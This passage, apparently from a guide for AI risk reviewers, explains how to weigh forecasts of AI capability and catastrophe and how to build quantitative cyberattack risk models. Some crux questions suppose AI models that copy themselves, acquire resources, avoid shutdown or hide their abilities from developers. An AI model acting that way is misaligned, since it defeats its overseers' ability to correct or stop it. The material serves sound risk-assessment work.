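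The most important result for risk assessment is that accuracy on these questions was unrelated to participants' long-run estimates. Every correlation was close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants had no distinctive view on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Neither group can therefore use its short-run record to support its long-run estimates. Superforecasters weren't more accurate on these questions, and the experts' better AI forecasts aren't evidence for the 3% estimate.

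The finding could still change, because it is based on only 38 questions over about two years. Questions that a no-change rule answers well also do little to separate good forecasters from lucky ones. More questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

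### Asking a panel every month

A tournament from 2022 can't show what people think after four years of AI progress. The institute therefore launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025, which surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. Panelists give dated forecasts, often as quantiles, and explain their reasons in writing. Reviewers can use the repeated surveys to see whether views are changing and to replace old forecasts with newer ones.

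A forecast can go out of date within weeks. In the panel's fourth survey, which closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that, soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% in early results, matching the forecast for 2030. A commenter noted that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem was therefore worth almost 7 percentage points, and the jump in score exaggerates the jump in ability.

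Summaries of the panel's results need checking too. Its fifth survey, published in February 2026, asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on a forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company Good Judgment objected that the institute's blog post made the superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but reviewers can avoid the problem by taking the numbers from the full report.

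A result in mathematics also surprised forecasters. The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems, each with a million-dollar prize for a solution. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A 5% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of 3.0. The forecast was only months old, so the long horizon of the 2022 tournament can't fully explain such misses.

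Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Because the misses on the olympiad, the three benchmarks and the programming test were all underestimates, reviewers should treat published forecasts of AI capabilities as more likely to be too slow than too fast. Some experts he spoke to don't think there is a problem, and they have a point, because 5% events should happen one time in twenty and people remember the surprises. A fixed correction, such as halving every predicted waiting time, would be harder to justify because nobody knows whether future errors will be the same size. A correction for capabilities also wouldn't apply to estimates of harm, which depend in part on what people do to prevent it.

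### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now produce forecasts too, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a human panel. The institute tests them on ForecastBench. The benchmark generates dataset questions automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes market questions from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026 several systems had probably caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, gathers recent information, has several models make forecasts and uses another model to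 combine them. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

"Parity" here means that the test found no clear difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like this one would arise by chance 41% of the time. The comparison also relies on human forecasts from 2024. The institute adjusts these statistically to cover newer questions and acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

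Market questions have a more serious problem, which is that the systems can see the market's price. If a price implies a 70% chance and a model answers 70%, its score mostly measures the skill of the people who traded. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without such a correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters with no real advantage would pass a 5% significance test by luck. A reviewer who already has a market price may therefore gain little by adding an AI forecast made from it. This doesn't show that humans are better, because the superforecasters'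 median didn't clearly beat the price either.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI systems with its own professional forecasters in a separate contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck, though four of the professionals did better than every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a public Metaculus competition in August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

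These results justify using good AI systems for ordinary questions that will soon be settled, such as whether a law will pass by March. Many questions in an AI risk assessment are different. Researchers haven't yet shown that AI systems are good at conditional questions, about what will happen if something else does. Causal questions are harder still. Companies that adopt a safeguard may have fewer incidents because they were already more careful, so correctly predicting that they'll have fewer incidents wouldn't show that the safeguard works.

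Causal forecasts are difficult to test in the real world because we can't rerun history. Alexander describes researchers at the institute using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to get around this. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare the effect with what an AI system predicted. Poor predictions in the game would be a clear reason to doubt the system's forecasts about the effects of AI policy, though good ones wouldn't prove that those forecasts are reliable.

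AI forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress, since they shared the low estimate for the Millennium problems. No AI system has a record on questions that take ten years to settle, because none has existed for that long. Reviewers should list an AI forecast separately from human ones, name the system and version, and say whether it had seen a market price or the human forecasts, so that they don't count the same opinion several times.

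### Rules for using a forecast

Every forecast should show the date it was made, including in summaries and charts, because the probability that an event will happen by a fixed deadline should usually fall as time passes without it. For example, a panel might give a 10% chance in January 2026 that some incident will happen by the end of 2030, with the risk spread evenly over the five years. If nothing has happened by January 2028, the chance for the remaining three years is 1 − 0.9^(3/5), or about 6%. The fall would be smaller if the panel expected most of the risk near the end, which is a reason to ask for probabilities by several deadlines.

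Reviewers should prefer an aggregate to any one person's forecast, unless that person has a long and relevant record. In the 2022 tournament, the gain in accuracy from taking a median was far larger than the difference between experts and superforecasters. Adding more forecasters doesn't always help. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, while a team of the ten best scored only 0.26 below. When two groups disagree as widely as those in the tournament did about extinction, with medians of 3% and 0.38%, reviewers should report both medians, because the average of 1.7% describes neither group.

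Compare every forecast of a measurable quantity with a simple trend. If developers disclosed 4 incidents of some kind in 2024, 8 in 2025 and 16 in 2026, a no-change rule predicts 16 for 2027. Adding another 8 gives 24, and doubling again gives 32. A reviewer should choose the form of the trend before looking at the panel's answer, or publish both versions. If the panel says 18, its written reasons should explain why growth will slow down. Past scores can help decide whom to believe:

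skill = 1 − (forecaster's average Brier score ÷ trend's average Brier score)

If the forecaster's average is 0.12 and the trend's is 0.10 on the same questions, the skill is −0.2, and the reviewer would have done better to use the trend. Reviewers can't make this comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there is no trend to extend.

Finally, reviewers should set an expiry date for each forecast when it enters the review. For AI capabilities, six months is a reasonable default, with an earlier expiry if a new result exceeds the forecast's 95% quantile or the panel publishes a newer survey. Under that rule, the 14% forecast for programming problems would have expired almost immediately. Forecasts about things that change more slowly, such as the number of large data centres, can last longer. Reviewers should keep expired forecasts on file and add their scores once the outcomes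 are known, because the next reviewer will need the forecasters' track record.

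## Handling probabilities of events that have never happened

Reviewers can't score a forecast that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 the way they can score a benchmark forecast after it expires, because the deadline is more than 70 years away and nobody would be alive to score it if the event happened. But people often quote such probabilities in arguments about AI policy, so anyone writing a risk assessment has to decide how to handle them.

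### The case for ignoring them

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard these probabilities. They describe three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that none works for human extinction caused by AI.

The usual way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, called a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, such as those in the same city. For AI, people have tried using extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused doesn't help much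 either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for current technology.

A forecaster can also derive a probability from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it must match the brain's, but that assumption is weakly supported and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

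The remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's track record. We wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens will land within a year, because the two subjects are too different. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster can have a good track record despite habitually overestimating tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives less than 1%. If they forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, they would need about a hundred million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better log score.

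That number is higher than necessary. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. A test of that size might be feasible with equipment failures, but it wouldn't show that skill at predicting equipment failures carries over to predicting extinction.

They also object on political grounds that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a guess that reasonable people can reject. Banning the open release of AI models would be one such restriction. They don't mind companies using such forecasts privately, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful.

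### A hundred worlds, and the one we have

Suppose we could watch 100 independent worlds like ours develop AI until 2100. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by then, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The chance that all 100 worlds survive is about 68% (0.9962¹⁰⁰) if the risk is 0.38%, and about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰) if it is 3%. Seeing all 100 survive would therefore favour the superforecasters' estimate over the experts' by about 14 to 1. That would be good evidence, but if the risk is 0.38%, we would need to watch about 790 worlds to have a 95% chance of seeing even one extinction.

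We have only one world to observe, and its survival to 2100 would be weak evidence for choosing between the superforecasters' view and the experts'. Superforecasters put the probability of survival at 99.62% and experts put it at 97%, a ratio of 1.03. If the world survives, someone who started with no preference between the two views should give the superforecasters' view a 50.7% chance of being right.

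### Decisions that depend on a probability anyway

A government that refuses to state a probability may still act as if it had one. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that the government values at a loss of $100 trillion. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above

$10 billion ÷ (0.5 × $100 trillion) = 0.02%

A government that rejects the programme as too expensive is acting as if the chance is below the break-even point. Both groups in the tournament put the chance much higher, so they could agree on the programme without settling their dispute. If the programme cost $1 trillion, the break-even point would be 2%, and the two groups would give opposite advice.

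A weakness of break-even calculations, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, is that almost any probability will justify almost any cost if the loss is large enough. They therefore recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay replied that the uncertainty also means the risk could be high, so policies should work well in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI, which is a defensible political position but doesn't follow from the unreliability of the estimates.

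Another commenter pointed out that an estimate may be low because it assumes people will take precautions. The chance that an asteroid will wipe us out is smaller if we count on people to deflect it, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Similarly, a forecaster might give AI catastrophe a very low probability because she expects strong safety measures, and her estimate would then be no argument against those measures. Reviewers should find out what each forecast assumes about safety measures.

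When people give numbers, it is also easier to see where they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They take this as evidence that people misread probabilities, but without the number, nobody would have known how unusual her optimism was. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities also make it possible to track who predicts AI progress well. That is true, but in the 2022 tournament, how well people predicted AI progress was unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

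### Paying people to predict each other

The tournament paid people for predicting others' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues recommend splitting forecasters with strong records into two separate groups that predict each other's medians. If a forecaster expects the other group to be careful and honest, her best strategy is to try to find the right answer herself.

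However, forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also win by all giving the same lazy answer. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and the prize would be the same. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do the same to win.

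Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything the other group won't know, such as an article in a language few people read. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

The method matched scoring on real outcomes in a randomised test with 1,284 online participants and ten questions on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. On a second measure, which covered the whole range each person gave, scoring on real outcomes did slightly better.

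This shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder, but the questions were about events less than four weeks away. Participants were also predicting the answers of superforecasters who were competing to predict the real outcomes. If the question is about extinction by 2100, neither group will ever be scored on the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the truth on such a question. They also warn that future forecasters can start from the tournament's published medians, which would make agreement between them less meaningful.

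Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the method would be worth using even if it improved only forecasts that look one to five years ahead. That is a reasonable goal, but such an improvement doesn't help estimate a probability for 2100.

### Linking near-term signs to the final outcome

Conditional questions ask how a probability would change if something else happened first. Suppose an expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that by 2030 researchers will find a model that hides its abilities from its developers, and says her estimate would then rise to 20%. Her estimate if the sign doesn't appear, x, has to satisfy

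0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × x = 10%

so x is 4% ÷ 0.70, or about 5.7%. If she says she would stay at 10% without the sign, her answers contradict each other, and a facilitator should ask which one she wants to change. People often overlook this half of the question. If a warning sign would make you more worried, its absence should make you less worried.

In 2030, reviewers can check whether the sign appeared and whether she revised her estimate as she said she would, but they still won't know whether 20% or 5.7% was right.

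A forecast of what will happen if a policy is adopted may not measure the policy's effect. Karger and colleagues describe a forecaster who expects more COVID-19 deaths if the government requires masks, even though she thinks masks save lives, because governments are more likely to require them when an outbreak is bad. They suggest asking what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged.

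### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

The 2022 tournament left open the possibility that the two sides had never properly understood each other. To test this, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024) ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of this group.

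The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33 of them.

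"Existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. These were the main results:

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100: first answer | 0.10% | 25% |
| Same question: final answer | 0.12% | 20% |
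| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Little of the small convergence between the concerned participants and the sceptics came from debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

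Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. Both sides agreed that very capable AI is likely this century, but disagreed about how soon it would far surpass humans in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that many large mammals died out when humans spread across the continents.

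Near-term events explained little of the disagreement. One of the most useful questions for narrowing it was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. The reduction is small partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%, since a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%.

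The project has some gaps. Its organisers calculated what people would believe if a sign failed to appear, as in the worked example above, instead of asking them. They also never asked about several signs appearing together, which could change people's views much more than one sign. The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, so it would be worth asking them again after the break-ins of 2026.

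Adversarial collaborations seldom produce a winner. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports a survey of 29 scholars who completed 13 such projects in various fields. About 34% said that someone had changed their mind, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated. The survey left out people who gave up on a project, so the true record may be worse. For a reviewer, the useful part of the AI project is its list of disagreements. Its figures of 20% and 0.12% don't show how expert opinion is distributed, because the organisers chose participants for their extreme views.

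### What surveys of AI researchers add

Surveys reach far more people, but their results depend heavily on wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues gave researchers different versions of a question about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% when the question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this outcome, and 10% when it asked the same about humans' inability to control AI. The second answer should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause the outcome.

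The definition of the event matters just as much. In the Delphi study of 272 experts, a million deaths within five years counted as a catastrophe, while the 22-person project required a collapse lasting a million years. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of that project thought extinction was perhaps one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

Selection can bias estimates of AI risk in either direction. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. But researchers who find the subject silly or are too busy building AI may also ignore the survey.

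Some people think sceptics of AI risk just don't know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with safety ideas. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, and only 21% knew it at least fairly well. This is the idea behind the argument that capable agents will resist shutdown. Experts who knew more about safety ideas tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

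This is weak evidence that ignorance causes scepticism. People who worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also randomly assigned people to read one of four short texts, which had no clear effect on their views. The sceptics in the 22-person project read far more and barely changed their views. Unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the doubts of well-informed sceptics, though it may explain some doubts among busy researchers.

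The same survey shows why quoting a single agree-or-disagree item is risky. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

### How quickly the numbers age

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

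Many estimates of the risk of catastrophe depend on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe by 2040 at 10% if AI reaches a given level of capability before 2030 and at 1% if it doesn't. If she raises the chance of AI reaching that level before 2030 from 50% to 90%, her overall estimate rises from 5.5% to 9.1%, even though she has learned nothing new about whether people can control AI. Reviewers should therefore record when each forecaster assumed AI would reach that level, so that they can tell which estimates are out of date.

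### When to report a number, a range or only the reasons

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. If you can see three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, but you have seen only half the die. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes that experts divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. The probability is then the share for a catastrophe divided by the sum of the shares for and against. An expert who says 25% could mean 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, or 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. In the second case, one new finding could change her answer completely.

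The exact shares are hard to use, because experts have little practice in giving them and different rules for combining them can give very different results. But Lohn also recommends simply asking experts how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. Those two questions cost almost nothing and belong in every elicitation. With the answers, reviewers can choose what to report:

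| Report | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One number | A clear rule will settle the question within a few years, the forecasters have a record on similar questions, and separate groups roughly agree | A developer confirms by 2028 that a model copied itself to an outside server |
| A range | The estimate comes from an explicit calculation, and people can measure its inputs or set sensible limits on them | Cost of removing a self-copying model |
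| Each group's answer | Informed groups differ by a factor of three or more, and no track record shows which to trust | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| Only the reasons | Answers change greatly with the wording or the method, or the organisers chose people for their extreme views | The 22-person project |

The factor of three is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference matters if it changes the decision, so reviewers should calculate the break-even probability whenever they know what a measure costs and what it would achieve. If every group's estimate is on the same side of the break-even probability, reviewers can report that the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If the estimates fall on both sides, the decision-maker needs to see each group's estimate, its date and exact wording, and the main reasons behind it.

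## Combining the evidence in one risk estimate

A range is only useful if readers can see the calculation behind it. In a risk assessment, that calculation is usually a risk model, an explicit chain from a hazard to a harm with a number or distribution at each step. Reviewers can use it to combine different kinds of evidence. They take the steps and their order from arguments about how a harm could happen, the baseline from past incidents, and the dates from forecasts, and they ask experts to estimate the steps nobody has measured. Health researchers work in a similar order. Watson and Lilford (2016), in *Integrating multiple sources of evidence*, use the literature and expert opinion to draw a causal model before they combine the data.

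### From an attack scenario to yearly damage

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe how to build such a model in six steps. They work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, and developed the method by modelling cyberattacks.

The first step is to choose scenarios. In one example, combining types of attacker, target and attack method gives 560 possibilities. The assessors keep those that are common in the historical record or that AI seems likely to change, and drop implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military systems.

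Next they break each scenario into four risk factors and multiply them to get the expected damage per year. These are invented numbers for one kind of ransomware attack:

| Risk factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that attempt it | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 100 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 1% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
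| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $60 million |

An attack's chance of success usually depends on several probabilities. If attackers have to get into a network and then install malware, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the two steps. If there are two independent ways in, a fraudulent email that works 20% of the time and a software flaw that works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. Small steps are easier to match with a test, but splitting an attack too finely adds errors. Experts may each imagine a different attack when they estimate the steps, and the product of their estimates may then not correspond to any attack that could really happen.

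The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the value of every factor for attackers who use little or no AI. The estimates come from incident reports, statistics and case studies, and an outside expert reviews them. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but this was a very small test, with only one reviewer and three errors.

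The fourth step is to choose an indicator of what an AI system can do, usually a benchmark of hacking tasks. The tasks must be relevant to the risk factor and hard enough that the best models still fail some of them.

In the fifth step, experts link the indicator to each risk factor. They consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve and estimate how often attackers with full access to that model would succeed. If they estimate 0.8% for one task and 1.2% for the next, the analyst can use 1% for a model whose limit lies halfway between them. When a new model comes out, the analyst can update the estimate from its benchmark score alone. But the link rests on the experts' judgment, so the risk estimate can be imprecise even when the benchmark score is precise.

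The last step is a simulation that draws one value for each factor from the experts' distributions, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to build a distribution of yearly damage. Each draw takes all its values from the same expert. Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts with a 1% chance of success, and another expects 1,000 attempts with a 10% chance. The first expects one success and the second 100, so the average is 50.5. Averaging each factor first would give 550 attempts at 5.5%, or about 30 successes, which combines assumptions that neither expert made.

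Uncertainty grows quickly as factors multiply. Suppose each of the four factors with AI could be three times higher or lower than in the table. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total could be about nine times higher or lower (3 to the power of √4), which gives a range of $7 million to $540 million. If all the errors go in the same direction, the total could be 81 times higher or lower.

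### Results from nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios. Their panel of security experts covered only the ransomware scenario, and simulated experts covered the other eight. In seven of the nine, estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. It was higher still with a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks they used.

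AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Each of the four factors contributed to the increase in some scenarios. Of 14 types of attack step, AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code there and doing the final damage.

The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. The estimates also varied more for harder benchmark tasks. The results are therefore least certain for the most capable AI systems, which a company most needs to know about.

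The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Its comparisons between factors are more useful. For example, a company that only tries to stop AI from making attackers more skilled would miss scenarios in which AI mainly helps them attack more often. Even these comparisons need checking with more human experts, because most of the estimates came from simulated experts.

### Estimating the damage from computer worms

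Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, use a much simpler model in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. In 2017 two worms that damaged data, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost roughly $1 billion and $10 billion. Both used leaked exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that the US National Security Agency had developed. Halstead and Righetti argue that writing exploits this powerful is the main obstacle for anyone else who wants to launch such a worm.

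They divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the chance that it could launch a damaging worm in the next year by the chance that at least one member would want to. They combine the classes with the formula used for two ways into a network, then multiply the result by the damage. They consider only the first major attack, because it could lead to better security or inspire copycats, and either would change the risk of a second.

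The baseline scenario assumes that AI stops improving. In the alternative scenario, a study finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write these exploits within three months of full-time work, and anyone can download the AI without safeguards. In the model, this ability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first attack. The top of each 90% range for expected damage is 10 to 100 times the bottom.

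Halstead and Righetti also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to estimate the risk directly, without using the model. These are the median answers for 2026:

| Question | Group | AI stops improving | AI can help write the exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
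| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Asking both ways exposed a problem with the baselines of $10 billion and $15 billion, which are at least ten times the historical average. Halstead and Righetti consider these baselines implausible and put more weight on the model and on the answers about a single large attack. The model and the direct answers both imply that risk would increase several times over, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because many of the same people supplied both sets of estimates after reading the same 16-page briefing. The samples were also small, with 21 respondents in the first round and 17 in the second.

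Even the historical baseline depends on judgment. Halstead and Righetti count two major attacks since 2009, which gives about 13% a year. But both attacks happened in 2017 and used exploits from the same leak. If we instead count years with a major attack, there was one in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025, or about 6%.

Forecasts supply the probability that AI gains the ability in time. If that probability is 30%, the median expert's figures imply a 21% chance of a $10 billion worm (0.30 × 41% + 0.70 × 12%). If it is 80%, they imply a 35% chance. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti write that both dates now look too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was far better at writing exploits than earlier models. An analyst can replace the outdated forecast and keep the rest of the calculation.

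The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey in May and June 2026 with questions about cybercrime losses and other harms, conditional on specific scenarios of AI progress.

Totals from different models are hard to compare because the models differ in their baselines and in what AI can change. SaferAI's baseline has little or no AI, while GovAI's includes all the AI that existed at the time of the survey. The cyber model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) subtracts baseline damage from damage with AI for each type of attack, then adds up the differences. In this model, AI increases the number of attacks and sometimes their chance of success, but not the damage each one does, whereas SaferAI's experts could change all four factors.

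### Steps that share a cause

The steps of an attack can depend on each other, just as Carlsmith's premises do. Suppose an attack has five steps and half of all attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers complete each step 80% of the time and unskilled ones 20%, so the average is 50%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5⁵, or 3%. The true chance of completing all five is 0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵, or 16%.

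A Bayesian network can handle this. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow from each cause to its effects. In this example, arrows run from the attacker's skill to each of the five steps. A table for each step gives its chance of success for skilled and unskilled attackers. If an attacker completes the first step, the chance that she is skilled rises from 50% to 80%, and her chance of completing the second step rises from 50% to 68%.

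*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends using Bayesian networks to decide when a risk has crossed the threshold of what is tolerable. An analyst can enter a new test result and recalculate the chance that the risk has crossed that threshold, or start from a successful attack and work back to its likely causes. The network can also include defences and how a company deploys its AI, which a model of a single attack might leave out.

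SaferAI's models are technically Bayesian networks too, but with many simplifications. For example, they don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people.

Adding the missing links takes a lot of information. If a yes-or-no node has ten yes-or-no causes, its table needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as defenders reacting to attackers, who then change their tactics. As a practical compromise, the analyst can include one or two important shared causes, such as the attacker's skill or the AI's general ability. The analyst can then run the model once with the remaining steps independent and once with them strongly linked, and publish both results.

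### Updating expert opinion with data

Bayesian synthesis starts with a prior, which is what people believe before they see a set of data, and uses the data to update it. *Factors affecting uptake of childhood immunisation* (Roberts, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2002) used it to combine 11 qualitative and 32 quantitative studies and identify what affects uptake. Expert judgment and the qualitative studies supplied a prior probability that each factor mattered, and the researchers updated it with the quantitative studies. They concluded that using only one kind of study could lead reviewers to miss relevant factors or misjudge their importance.

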